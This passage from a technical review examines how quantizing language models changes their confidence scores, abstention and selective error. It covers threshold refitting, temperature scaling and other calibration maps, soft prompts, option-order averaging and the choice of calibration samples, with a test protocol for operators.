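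That result doesn't show what happens when a detector trained on the original model is attached to the quantized copy. Rounding shifts the hidden states as well as the logits, so the detector's inputs would differ from those it was trained on. The study also has no 16-bit baseline. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) compares a different kind of detector at 16, 8 and 4 bits, for both short and sentence-length answers. It reports the results as AUROC, so an operator would still have to check whether a cutoff chosen at 16 bits flags the answers it should at 4 bits.

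### Written "I don't know" replies

A model can also abstain by answering "I don't know". *GLiDE* distinguishes this option, which the model learns to choose, from a confidence threshold, which the calling program applies after the model has finished and can change at any time. A system can use both, accepting "I don't know" when the model chooses it and passing on any other answer with low confidence. The two need separate tests after quantization, because refitting the threshold can't bring back "I don't know" replies that the model no longer writes.

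There appear to be no published measurements of how often models write such replies before and after weight quantization. The SQuAD2 test comes close, but it scores two fixed options instead of written replies. The nearest evidence on written replies comes from a different kind of compression. *Compression-Aware Abstention* (Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari, 2026) studied methods that save memory by discarding part of the stored context, which can remove the evidence for an answer. When this happened, the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B often invented an answer. Extra training on when to answer and when to decline reduced invented answers from 232 to 7.

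Simply instructing models to say when the context was insufficient made them abstain too often. With 80% of the context kept, they declined about half of the questions they still had the evidence to answer, compared with 6% to 10% after the training on mixed compression methods. A test of written abstention therefore needs both answerable and unanswerable questions, with separate results for each.

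The mix of questions also affects abstention scores. Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari found that a rule based only on the amount of context, which declined whenever less than 80% remained, scored 93% overall, compared with 86% for the trained model. The rule succeeded because most questions with little context were unanswerable and most with plenty were answerable. Testers of a quantized model can avoid this problem by choosing answerable and unanswerable questions of similar length and topic, and by counting right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

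### A test protocol

Operators have to test their own safeguards because the published evidence has gaps. The following procedure applies to any safeguard that compares a score with a threshold. It needs questions with known answers that resemble the service's real traffic. In the ARC-Challenge experiment, a shift toward harder questions pushed Qwen3-4B's selective error over budget in 47% of trials, with no change to the model.

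1. **Set the limits in advance.** Decide the highest acceptable selective error and the lowest acceptable coverage, for example 10% and 50%. Divide the questions at random into a fitting set and a test set.

2. **Apply the old threshold to both models.** Run the original and the copy on the test set through the service's own prompt and code. Report coverage, selective error and the number of wrong answers returned per 1,000 questions. Count the questions that cross the threshold upward and downward, and the error rate in each group. In Case B this would show 100 answers crossing upward, 40 of them wrong. With 600 answered questions and a selective error of 10%, the 95% interval is about 2.4 points either way, so a much smaller test could miss a serious increase.

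3. **Refit the threshold on the copy.** Use only the fitting set to choose the new threshold, then measure coverage and selective error on the test set. If the tester chose and evaluated the threshold on the same questions, the result would look better than it is. Compare the models at equal coverage too. If the copy makes more errors at the same coverage, its accuracy or its ranking has worsened, and a new threshold can't fully repair that.

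4. **Collect fresh questions near the boundary.** Ordinary test sets contain few answers close to the threshold, where small shifts change decisions. *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026) measures this directly for image classifiers, by counting how often quantization changes the decision among the cases closest to the original's boundary. For a confidence threshold, gather a few hundred new questions on which either model's confidence is within about 0.10 of its threshold. Selecting by the original alone would miss the answers in Case B, which started at 0.60, well below the threshold of 0.80. Report the results for these questions separately, because they would distort the overall coverage and selective error if the tester simply added them to the rest.

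5. **Repeat the main counts for each language, subject and group of users that matters.** The minimum of 29 answered questions for a 10% limit applies to each group separately, and a group with any errors needs many more.

6. **Choose the threshold or reject the copy.** If the old threshold meets both limits on the test set and near the boundary, the operator can keep it. If only the new one does, the operator has to deploy it together with the copy. If no threshold meets both limits, the copy can't replace the original in this system without further repair.

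7. **Watch coverage after release.** This needs no answer key and would reveal either Case A or Case B within a few hundred questions. It would not reveal equal numbers of answers crossing in opposite directions, so someone should also check a random sample of the returned answers.

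## Correcting confidence after quantization

A system with a single confidence threshold may need no correction, because the operator can refit the threshold on the quantized copy. In Case A of the previous section, the system would return the same answers, with the same errors, whether the operator applied a formula that turned 0.78 back into 0.90 or lowered the threshold to 0.70. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves this for every formula whose output always rises with its input. Such a formula does not change the error-detection AUROC or the available combinations of coverage and selective error.

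Correcting confidence is worthwhile when the confidence value itself matters, for example when people read it or a router compares it with another model's confidence. Some methods also improve the confidence ranking or the answers, but they need training or extra computation.

### Temperature scaling

**Temperature scaling** divides every logit by the same positive number, T, before the softmax:

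p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it. In the four-option example from the beginning, quantization changed the logits to 2.3, 0.8, −0.1 and −1.2, which raised confidence in A from 0.64 to 0.74. Dividing these logits by a T of 1.3 gives 1.77, 0.62, −0.08 and −0.92. Confidence in A falls to 0.65, so the service with a threshold of 0.70 hands the question over, as it did before quantization.

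To find T, the tester needs questions with known answers:

1. Run the quantized copy on the questions and save its logits.
2. For each candidate T, divide the logits by T, apply softmax and compute the negative log-likelihood (NLL).
3. Keep the T with the lowest NLL.
4. Measure calibration with that T on different questions.

Suppose the copy answers 100 two-option questions, always with a margin of 2.0 logits, and gets 73 right.

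| T | Margin after division | Confidence | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.88 | 0.667 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.79 | 0.594 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.583 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.594 |

The best of these values is T = 2, which lowers confidence to 73%, the same as the accuracy. Real questions have different margins, so a single T can only balance the errors among them.

Temperature scaling never changes an answer, because dividing all the logits by the same number preserves their order. It can change how questions rank by confidence, but only when they have more than two options. Suppose the model gives the options of one question probabilities of 0.64, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.12, and those of another 0.60, 0.40 and almost nothing for the rest. At a T of 2, confidence in the top answer falls to 0.43 on the first question and 0.55 on the second, so the second now ranks higher.

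However high T is, temperature scaling can't lower confidence in the top option below an equal share, which is 0.50 with two options. Shen reached this limit when scaling stated confidence, which has to be treated as a two-way choice between right and wrong. Shen tested eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights on ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA, using the default quantized builds in Ollama, a program for running models locally. In 8 of the 22 combinations of model and question set, the best T was 100, the upper limit of the search, which brings almost every confidence to about 0.50. Scaling reduced Gemma3-1B's ECE on ARC from 0.687 to 0.262, and it could go little lower because the model got only 25.5% of the questions right.

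### Maps with more freedom

Other corrections have more adjustable numbers. Here c is the confidence in the chosen answer, and its log-odds are ln(c / (1 − c)).

| Map | What it does | Can it change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic (Platt) | Multiplies the log-odds of c by a and adds b | No |
| Isotonic, applied to c | Replaces c with a step function that never falls | No |
| Option bias | Adds a separate offset to each option's logit | Yes |
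| Vector | Gives each option's logit its own multiplier and offset | Yes |
| Matrix | Makes each new logit a weighted mix of all the old ones | Yes |
| Dirichlet | Does the same with log-probabilities | Yes |

The logistic map can go below the floor because of its offset b. With a = 0.5 and b = −1.5, a confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.40 and one of 0.60 becomes 0.21. As *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) points out, setting b to zero gives temperature scaling, so there is usually little reason to use the more limited version. For Gemma3-1B on ARC, the logistic map cut ECE to 0.030. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) found a similar difference for the stated confidence of Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA, a set of factual questions. Temperature scaling cut ECE from 0.568 to 0.302, while the logistic map cut it to 0.008. On MMLU, where the same model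 started at 0.176, both methods brought ECE below 0.03.

An isotonic map can follow any rising pattern, but it creates ties between answers that had different confidences. Suppose four equal-sized groups of answers have confidences of 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 and are right 50%, 65%, 60% and 85% of the time. Accuracy drops from 65% to 60% as confidence rises from 0.70 to 0.80, so the map merges those two groups and gives both a confidence of 0.625. No threshold can separate them afterwards. In Shen's tests, isotonic maps reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3, and in the worst cases left only one.

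These maps don't need much data. On mathematics questions, *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that 50 examples with known answers were enough to improve calibration substantially. Shen used 200. But a correction can make calibration slightly worse when the model is already well calibrated. Qwen2.5-14B started with an ECE of 0.023 on ARC, and both temperature scaling and the logistic map raised it to 0.033.

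A confidence signal can have a low ECE after correction and still barely distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Gemma3-1B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.516 on ARC, barely better than chance, so the corrected model is well calibrated mainly because it gives nearly every answer a confidence of about 0.25. Shen could certify a threshold that limited selective error to 20% for only 3 of the 22 combinations.

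### Correcting an error that the original already had

Yang and colleagues fitted a temperature for each combination of model and question set, then compared the 4-bit copies with the originals. The table shows the average difference from the original on the six sets where every question has an answer. ECE differences are in percentage points, and a negative number means the copy did better.

| 4-bit copy | ECE before | ECE after | NLL before | NLL after |
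|---|---|---|---|---|
| NF4 | +1.5 | −5.0 | +0.078 | −0.076 |
| GPTQ, Wikipedia text | +1.5 | −4.8 | +0.091 | −0.037 |
| GPTQ, random questions | +0.2 | −5.5 | +0.046 | −0.066 |

Comparing the calibration of a 4-bit model with a fitted temperature to that of its original is misleading here, because the originals apparently received no correction. Temperature scaling removed 6.5 points of ECE from the NF4 copies, but quantization had added only 1.5 of them. The original models already had the other 5 points, and fitting a temperature to them would probably remove most of that error too. A fair comparison would fit a separate temperature to each model and test both on new questions. Yang and colleagues describe no separate fitting set, although fitting a single temperature to several hundred questions is unlikely to cause much overfitting.

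Khan and T ran a cleaner test of the logistic map in November 2026, fitting it on half of their 8,398 multiple-choice questions and measuring the 8-bit copies of Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B on the other half. One version of the map used only the entropy of the option probabilities, and another also used the top probability and the margin.

| Confidence | 0.6B ECE | 0.6B Brier score | 1.7B ECE | 1.7B Brier score |
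|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.181 | 0.260 | 0.212 | 0.235 |
| Logistic map of entropy | 0.032 | 0.222 | 0.073 | 0.186 |
| Logistic map of all three | 0.014 | 0.221 | 0.021 | 0.178 |

The correction is large and adds almost no computation per answer. It did not change the confidence ranking, and the smaller model's AUROC was 0.682 both before and after. Again, only the quantized copies received the correction. In tests by Khan and colleagues, 8-bit rounding hardly changed the smaller model's ECE, so nearly all of the calibration error that the correction removed must have come from the original model.

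A map fitted on one kind of question may not suit another. Shen found that the best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on ARC and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. An operator whose traffic mixes several kinds of question should check the correction on each kind and fit separate maps if the system can tell them apart.

### Higher accuracy, lower agreement

Temperature scaling can't restore an answer that quantization changed. Maps that treat each option separately can, but they also change answers that quantization had preserved. Yang and colleagues compared both types on the six question sets, averaging over all their quantized copies. Distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the copy's and the original's option probabilities, which is zero when the probabilities are identical.

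| Correction | Accuracy | Agreement with original | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 82.5% | 0.032 |
| Adaptive temperature | 68.3% | 82.5% | 0.045 |
| Option bias | 69.9% | 81.5% | 0.033 |
| Vector | 70.3% | 77.7% | 0.052 |
| Matrix | 69.9% | 77.2% | 0.055 |
| Dirichlet | 69.9% | 77.4% | 0.055 |
| Isotonic | 69.9% | 77.1% | 0.056 |

The isotonic map changes answers here because Yang and colleagues applied it to the option scores, not just to the confidence in the chosen answer. The vector map raised accuracy by two points but lowered agreement by almost five, while the option-bias map, which uses only offsets, raised accuracy by 1.5 points and lowered agreement by one. Option bias is therefore the most attractive of these maps for a copy that has started to favor one letter, since an offset can counter that preference directly. None of the maps brought accuracy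 up to the original models' average of 72.3%.

Maps that adjust each option also depend on the position of the correct answers. In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen used, the correct option came first in all 817 questions until Shen shuffled them. A vector map fitted to such questions could learn to choose A every time. Yang and colleagues also used 817 TruthfulQA questions and don't mention shuffling in their description of the prompts. On the group of three question sets that includes TruthfulQA, their vector map raised accuracy from 62.0% to 79.9%, far above the original models' 64.8%. If accuracy on TruthfulQA alone rose from about 50% to 100%, the average would rise by 17 points, which is nearly the whole gain. However, offsets alone lowered accuracy on the same sets to 59.9%, which doesn't fit this explanation. The six-set results are still a safer guide, and anyone fitting one of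 these maps should shuffle the options first.

### Calibrated, or faithful to the original

These results involve two different goals, calibration and faithfulness. Faithfulness means that the quantized copy gives the confidences the original model would have given, even where they were wrong. Yang and colleagues use a two-option question to show how these goals conflict. The second option is correct, but the original gives the options 0.55 and 0.45, while the copy gives them 0.45 and 0.55. Moving the copy to 0.10 and 0.90 improves its NLL but takes it further from the original, and restoring the original's choice makes the answer wrong.

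The goals can conflict even when no answer changes. If the original model gives 90% confidence to answers that are right 70% of the time, a faithful copy has to be overconfident by 20 points. This conflict probably explains why the adaptive temperature in the table above increased the distance from the original.

The choice of goal depends on how the confidence will be used. If the operator has tuned thresholds and routers to the original model and can't retune them, the quantized model's confidence should match the original's. If people will read 0.80 as an 80% chance of being right, the operator should fit the correction to questions with known answers and then reset every threshold that depends on the confidence.

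A tester can fit T to the original model without an answer key by running both models on the same questions and choosing the T that brings the copy's probabilities closest to the original's. In the four-option example, a T of 1.3 gives the copy 0.65, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.04, close to the original's 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03.

In *TempQuant*, Athmaram, Ma and Rao (2026) applied this approach to text generation. They searched for the temperature and top-p (a cutoff that excludes unlikely tokens) that brought a quantized model's next-token probabilities closest to the original's. For a 3-bit GPTQ copy of Qwen3-4B and a requested temperature of 0.6, the best match was a temperature of 1.01 with no cutoff. Accuracy on the MATH problems was 23.7% with the default settings, 33.8% with the settings that Qwen recommends for its quantized models, and 51.0% with the fitted settings. Tuning the temperature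 on graded answers gave nearly the same value but required about 7,800 of them.

Much of the accuracy gain seems to have come from stopping endless repetition. The share of responses that reached the length limit fell from 89% to 47.5%, and the method didn't improve R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which rarely repeats itself. The gain is therefore weak evidence of how well the same approach would restore a confidence score.

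Athmaram and colleagues also found that using a single temperature is a compromise between two cases. Where quantization had changed the most likely token, a higher temperature usually helped, because it returned some probability to the original model's top token. Where the top token was unchanged, a lower temperature usually fitted better. The best compromise depends on how the tester measures the difference between the two models' predictions. The version of KL divergence that heavily penalizes giving too little probability to tokens that were likely under the original led to higher temperatures than the reverse version did. A tester fitting a copy to its original should therefore also check the decisions that matter, such as how many questions cross the service's threshold.

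### Training a soft prompt

Zhong and colleagues propose a more expensive repair for yes/no probability and stated confidence. A **soft prompt** is a series of vectors that the software places in front of the question, in the form that words take after the model's first layer. Unlike the vectors for real words, they can take any value. Zhong and colleagues start from the text of an ordinary instruction, freeze the quantized weights and train 256 of these vectors to minimize

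L = −Σ_i log P(t_{i+1} | q, e₁, …, e_k, t₁, …, t_i)

Here q is the question, e₁ to e_k are the soft-prompt vectors, and the t's are the tokens of the training text. This is the usual next-token prediction loss. Each training example contains a question, the correct answer, the model's answer and a label showing whether the model's answer was right, so the trained vectors can help the model predict whether its answers are right.

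Zhong and colleagues justify the loss with a theorem that perplexity is an upper bound on their upper bound calibration error (UBCE). They use "perplexity" to mean the summed negative log-probability of the correct answer's tokens. Their proof shows only that binary cross-entropy is an upper bound on UBCE. For a right answer with confidence c, the penalty is 1 − c under UBCE and −ln c under binary cross-entropy, which is never smaller. At a confidence of 0.80, these are 0.20 and 0.22. Cross-entropy is never smaller for wrong answers either.

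But that cross-entropy concerns the model's confidence that an answer is right, and the theorem concerns the probability of the answer's text. A model could give the correct answer's text a probability of 1 but, when asked whether the answer is correct, give "yes" a probability of 0. The supposed upper limit on UBCE would then be 0, even though UBCE would be 1. The argument works only if the loss covers the confidence judgment itself, as a diagram of the method suggests it does. Even then, lowering the limit doesn't guarantee that UBCE falls, and UBCE can reward overconfidence.

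Training lowered the error in 38 of 48 measurements and improved the Brier score in 19 of 24. The table shows how the Brier score changed.

| Model | Yes/no, ARC | Yes/no, CommonsenseQA | Stated, ARC | Stated, CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, bitsandbytes | −11% | −6% | +13% | +16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPTQ | −16% | +16% | −32% | −14% |
| Mistral-7B, bitsandbytes | −43% | −42% | −27% | −44% |
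| Mistral-7B, GPTQ | −41% | −35% | −28% | −26% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, bitsandbytes | +3% | +5% | −53% | −44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPTQ | −10% | −15% | −50% | −40% |

The worst results are in UBCE, which rose by between 40% and 53% in all four tests of Qwen's yes/no probability. The GPTQ copy's Brier score improved in the same tests, so its rise in UBCE probably reflects the flaws of that measure. For the bitsandbytes copy, both measures got worse.

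These percentages compare each quantized copy with itself before training. Zhong and colleagues didn't train a soft prompt for the originals, so the percentages don't show how much of the improvement undoes damage from quantization. Many of the reductions are much larger than the increases that quantization had caused. Quantization had hardly changed Mistral's Brier score, but training then lowered it by 26% to 44%, so most of that improvement must come from correcting errors the original also had.

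Zhong and colleagues also compared their soft prompt with temperature scaling and isotonic maps on Mistral and ARC. Temperature scaling got Brier scores of 0.249 to 0.251, almost exactly what a constant confidence of 0.50 would get, which suggests that it could not go lower. The soft prompt did much better on yes/no probability, with 0.181 and 0.176. On the stated confidence of the bitsandbytes copy, however, it scored 0.286, worse than the isotonic map's 0.248, although they claim a win on every measure. The comparison did not include a logistic map, which needs much less compute than a soft prompt and might have matched part of its improvement.

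Soft prompts can change the answers too. Mistral's accuracy on the two training tasks rose by seven points on average, but Llama's accuracy on MMLU fell from 66.7% to 64.9%, and by almost five points on the computer science questions. An operator could avoid changing the answers by using the soft prompts only in the query that asks about confidence. Training made 50 passes through up to 4,000 examples from each question set. At the reported speeds, that takes up to 19 hours for a bitsandbytes copy and 28 hours for a GPTQ copy on an 80-gigabyte A100.

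### Averaging over option orders

Asking a multiple-choice question again with the options in a different order can improve both the confidence and the answer. Khan and colleagues show each question in four orders, ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, so that every option appears once in each position. They then average each option's probability across the four orders. On one question about what to have at home during a power failure, the 4-bit Qwen3-0.6B chose position A in all four orders, whichever option was there. Averaging canceled this position bias and gave the correct option a probability of 0.38, compared with 0.24 for the runner-up.

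Unlike most of the studies above, this one also applied the same treatment to the original model. Each cell shows the figure for one order on the left and the average over four orders on the right.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, 16-bit | 49.4% → 54.7% | 67.6% → 57.9% | 0.182 → 0.032 | 0.687 → 0.721 |
| 0.6B, 4-bit | 35.1% → 47.7% | 68.3% → 39.1% | 0.332 → 0.087 | 0.560 → 0.658 |
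| 1.7B, 16-bit | 67.4% → 71.3% | 91.4% → 79.7% | 0.240 → 0.084 | 0.777 → 0.796 |
| 1.7B, 4-bit | 61.8% → 66.7% | 90.2% → 74.8% | 0.284 → 0.086 | 0.750 → 0.782 |

Averaging improved every measure in every row, which remapping a single confidence score cannot do. In the larger model, it also closed almost all of the ECE gap between the quantized copy and the original. In the smaller model, the quantized copy was still less well calibrated than the original with averaging applied to both.

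The smaller copy also went from overconfident by 33 points to underconfident by almost 9. With an average confidence of 39%, few of its answers would pass a threshold of 0.70, so the operator has to refit the threshold or add a logistic map. A low ECE can be misleading here too. At 3 bits, averaging lowered the smaller model's ECE to 0.054, but its accuracy was 26%, about the same as guessing.

Averaging also helps with errors that don't come from rounding. When Khan and colleagues replaced the 4-bit rounding error with random noise of equal strength, averaging cut ECE from 0.224 to 0.022 in the smaller model and from 0.319 to 0.057 in the larger one.

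Averaging over four orders takes four runs of the model. Khan and colleagues compare methods by how much weight data the processor reads. One 4-bit run requires 0.27 times as much data as a 16-bit run, and four require 1.06 times as much, so the saving in data read disappears, though the 4-bit copy still takes less memory. Two orders at 6 bits require only 0.78 times as much and were more accurate than four at 4 bits, with 53.6% against 47.8% for the smaller model and 70.6% against 66.8% for the larger. If the software processes all four orders together, it reads the weights only once, which greatly reduces the data read for averaging.

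### Asking a copy at another precision

People who run models locally often have the same model at two precisions, so one copy could check the other. Khan and T had lower-precision copies score an 8-bit copy's answers and tested whether those scores catch errors better than the 8-bit copy's own entropy. They also tried asking the 8-bit copy again with each answer option moved by one position. In the table, Cost is measured in runs of the 8-bit copy, and the last two columns give AUROC.

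| Error signal | Extra cost | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the 8-bit answer | 0 | 0.682 | 0.767 |
| 6-bit copy's probability for the answer | 0.76 | 0.684 | 0.766 |
| Probability for the answer after reordering | 1.00 | 0.732 | 0.809 |

The second precision added almost no information beyond entropy. For the smaller model, the difference was 0.001 (95% interval −0.009 to +0.011), whereas reordering added 0.049 (0.031 to 0.067). A 6-bit copy reading the same prompt probably mostly repeats the information in the 8-bit copy's entropy. The second-precision signal had a rank correlation of 0.83 with entropy, compared with 0.47 for the reordering signal.

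Khan and T also tested whether quantization errors reveal more about mistakes than random noise does. They added noise to the small model's weights with the same overall strength as 4-bit rounding error. The 4-bit copy's probability for the answer had an AUROC of 0.550, while three noisy copies averaged 0.597 and ranged from 0.531 to 0.649. Noise matched separately within each group of weights averaged 0.511 over two draws. The draws vary too much to rank the methods, but they give no evidence that rounding works better than random noise. Khan and T ran this control only at 4-bit strength, where the signal was weak, and not at 6 bits, where it was strongest.

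Combining the smaller model's three confidence measures with the reordering signals in a logistic map helped somewhat. The map reached an AUROC of 0.742 and a Brier score of 0.204, compared with a Brier score of 0.221 without the reordering signals. Averaging the two orders on every question also raised accuracy from 49.5% to 52.3%.

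## Choosing a quantization that preserves confidence

An operator can influence a quantized model's confidence before applying any correction, either when making the quantized copy or when picking among published versions. The main choices are the quantization sample, the number of bits, the model size and whether to train the model with the rounding in place.

### What the quantization sample does

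If W is a layer's original weights, Ŵ the rounded weights and X the inputs that the quantization sample produces at that layer, GPTQ tries to minimize the change in the layer's output,

‖WX − ŴX‖²

In GPTQ, an error in a weight matters only in proportion to the inputs that weight receives when the model runs on the sample text. Suppose one input is about 0.1 on web text but 2.0 on questions that the accompanying passage doesn't answer. A rounding error of 0.03 in its weight changes the layer's output by 0.003 on web text and by 0.06 on those questions. If the sample contains only web text, reducing that rounding error barely lowers the output error that GPTQ minimizes.

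Yang and colleagues argue that ordinary text can leave out the inputs that control close decisions. A random sample can also leave them out by chance. If a share ρ of the available texts lies near a decision boundary, the probability that n random texts include none of them is (1 − ρ)ⁿ. With ρ at 1%, that probability is 28% for 128 texts and 5% for about 300.

*Saliency-Aware Regularized Quantization Calibration for Large Language Models* (2026) found that matching the original model well on the calibration sample was not enough to preserve its behavior, especially at 2 and 3 bits. It also found that GPTQ got much worse at those precisions when the sample was small.

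The effect of the calibration sample may not show up in accuracy. *When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization* (2026) compared two samples on six models. For GPTQ and AWQ at 3 bits, the difference in average accuracy over ten tasks was small, and its interval included zero. But in the SQuAD2 test described earlier, changing the sample changed many of the GPTQ copies' decisions about whether a question had an answer.

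### Selecting the questions that the original doubts

Yang and colleagues propose filling most of the sample with questions on which the original model is nearly undecided. Their method has six steps:

1. Collect candidate questions. They used 512 training questions from ARC-Challenge and 512 from SQuAD2.
2. Run the original model on every candidate and save the option probabilities.
3. Compute each candidate's doubt, which is 1 − (p₁ − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest probabilities. Probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48 give a doubt of 0.96, while 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.10.
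4. Take the most doubtful candidates until they fill a chosen share r of the sample, with a balance of answerable and unanswerable questions from SQuAD2. For a sample of 128 texts and an r of 0.75, this means 96 questions. Append the original's top option or options to each one.
5. Fill the other 32 places with Wikipedia text or random questions.
6. Run GPTQ as usual.

The doubt score can be computed without an answer key, and the resulting quantized model is the same size and speed as any other GPTQ version. A question can be hard for the original model and still have a low doubt score. For example, if the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to a wrong option, the doubt score is only 0.10.

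The table shows how the choice of sample affected the SQuAD2 decisions, averaged over eight models. The change in answer rate is in percentage points.

| Sample of 128 texts | Agreement | Change in answer rate |
|---|---|---|
| No doubtful questions (r = 0) | 81.0% | 16.0 |
| 32 doubtful questions (r = 0.25) | 81.1% | 16.4 |
| 64 doubtful questions (r = 0.50) | 81.4% | 16.0 |
| 96 doubtful questions (r = 0.75) | 85.0% | 10.0 |
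| 128 doubtful questions (r = 1) | 80.8% | 16.6 |
| Questions with the least doubt | 81.8% | 15.3 |
| Questions with the highest loss on the correct answer | 81.9% | 15.1 |

The sample with 96 doubtful questions had the highest agreement, but agreement doesn't rise steadily as the number of doubtful questions increases to 96. The samples with 0, 32 and 64 are within half a point of one another, and the sample of only doubtful questions has the lowest agreement in the table. Questions that the original model was sure about gave higher agreement than four of the five ratios.

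Much of the improvement over ordinary text seems to come from simply including questions. Agreement was 74.5% with Wikipedia text alone and 81.0% with the r = 0 sample, which also draws on random questions. The doubtful questions added four points at one ratio and almost nothing at the others. The candidates included SQuAD2 training questions in the same format as the test, so a service whose questions look different from its candidates may gain less.

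Chance could explain part of the peak at 0.75, because Yang and colleagues built the samples with a single random seed. Halving or doubling the size of the r = 0.50 sample moved agreement by about one point, which gives a rough idea of how much such results vary. The peak remains without Llama-3.2-1B, the model that distorted the SQuAD2 averages, but its lead could then be as small as 0.6 points. Agreement without that model is 93.6% at 0.75 and, based on the averages in the table, at most 93.0% at any other ratio.

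### Why the best ratio is hard to predict

Yang and colleagues use a mixture argument to explain why no single sample should suit every service. They treat the sample as a mixture of doubtful questions, with share r, and ordinary text. They treat the service's traffic as a mixture of the same two kinds, with doubtful questions making up a share θ. For any one quantized copy, they define a loss between 0 and 1 that measures how far the copy departs from the original, for example 1 when the answer changes and 0 when it doesn't. They prove that

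|average loss on traffic − average loss on sample| ≤ |θ − r|

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the two mixtures, the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of texts. If 10% of the traffic and 75% of the sample are doubtful, the two losses can differ by up to 0.65. If the sample is also 10% doubtful, the losses must be equal. This is a reason to use a sample that matches the traffic.

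The formula assumes that the two kinds of text don't overlap, but some random questions will also be doubtful. Overlap reduces the distance to |θ − r| times the distance between the two kinds. This makes the limit smaller, but it is still lowest when r equals θ. A more serious problem is that real traffic may include texts unlike either kind.

Even if the assumptions hold, the limit doesn't identify the best ratio, because it compares two losses for the same copy and changing r produces a different copy. Suppose half of the traffic is doubtful. A copy made with r = 0.50 might have a loss of 0.20 on its sample, and so 0.20 on the traffic. A copy made with r = 0.75 might have a loss of 0.10 on its sample, and the limit would then allow a loss of up to 0.35 on the traffic. If its actual loss on the traffic is 0.12, the second copy is better, even though its sample matches the traffic less well.

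GPTQ also minimizes errors in layer outputs, not this loss, so Yang and colleagues describe the result as a design principle rather than an exact predictor of the best ratio. For example, if every SQuAD2 decision counted as doubtful, r = 1 would be the best ratio under this argument, but it had the lowest agreement of the five ratios.

### Where ordinary samples or NF4 do better

On the six multiple-choice sets where every question has an answer, the boundary-heavy sample (r = 0.75) no longer has an advantage. Yang and colleagues ranked 22 quantized versions by six measures of closeness to the original model, including agreement, confidence shift and margin drift. With 22 versions, an average rank of 11.5 is the middle. Distance is again the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the original.

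| 4-bit copy | Average rank | Agreement | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, questions with the lowest top probability | 9.0 | 83.6% | 0.028 |
| GPTQ, random questions in the task's format | 9.1 | 83.6% | 0.028 |
| GPTQ, questions with the highest loss | 9.2 | 83.3% | 0.029 |
| GPTQ, questions with the least doubt | 9.5 | 83.3% | 0.029 |
| GPTQ, half doubtful questions | 9.9 | 83.2% | 0.029 |
| NF4, no sample | 10.5 | 86.4% | 0.024 |
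| GPTQ, three-quarters doubtful questions | 11.9 | 81.8% | 0.032 |

The top five samples in the table are nearly equal, although they favor quite different questions. Random questions in the right format therefore seem good enough for an ordinary multiple-choice service, and the operator doesn't need to score candidates to choose them.

NF4 has the best agreement and the smallest distance without using any sample. Its confidence also shifted least, by an average of 1.9 points over all nine question sets, compared with 3.2 to 3.7 for GPTQ with random questions and 5.8 for GPTQ with Wikipedia text. But its results seem uneven. It finished in the top five for 12 of the 48 pairs of model and question set, as often as any other version in the table, yet its rank is middling, so it must have ranked poorly in many of the rest. Its steadier confidence can also let more errors pass a fixed threshold,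 as described earlier. Yang and colleagues' SQuAD2 tables leave out NF4, so they don't show whether it would have preserved those decisions better than GPTQ with a boundary-heavy sample.

With AWQ, the benefit of a boundary-heavy sample depends on the question set. Each cell shows the average results over eight models, with Wikipedia text on the left and the boundary-heavy sample on the right.

| Question set | Accuracy | ECE | Agreement |
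|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 69.9% → 71.5% | 0.119 → 0.104 | 85.2% → 86.6% |
| SQuAD2 | 64.7% → 63.0% | 0.212 → 0.250 | 84.8% → 85.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 53.3% → 49.9% | 0.237 → 0.251 | 80.4% → 79.3% |

On SQuAD2, the boundary-heavy sample lowered AWQ's accuracy and also raised its ECE by almost four points. In the three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, this sample did better than Wikipedia text across the three question sets, with 91.4% agreement compared with 89.5%. But random questions reached 91.2%, so choosing questions the model was unsure about again added little.

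These results are a reason to make several quantized copies of the model and test each one on the service's own decisions. Yang and colleagues ran all their experiments on one graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory, so this is practical for models of up to about 8 billion weights. As with thresholds, the operator should use one set of questions to choose a copy and another to test it.

### A larger model or more bits

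When memory is fixed, an operator can often choose between a small model at 16 bits and a larger one at 4 bits. Ferdous compared these options on the damaged food photographs. Qwen2-VL-2B takes about 4 gigabytes at 16 bits and Qwen2-VL-7B takes about 3.6 gigabytes at 4 bits, counting only the nominal weights.

| Measure | 2B, 16-bit | 7B, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.904 | 0.935 |
| AUROC of token probability | 0.95 | 0.98 |
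| Average error rate over all coverage levels | 0.017 | 0.008 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.69 |

The larger model was better on every measure, and Ferdous recommends using memory for more weights instead of more bits per weight. But the advantage in token-probability AUROC is only 0.03, and the 7B model made only about 120 errors in 1,900 replies. Ferdous also didn't test the 7B model at 16 bits, so the comparison doesn't show how much less reliable quantization made its confidence. Its stated confidence was still a poor signal, with an AUROC of 0.60 or less in 8 of the 19 conditions.

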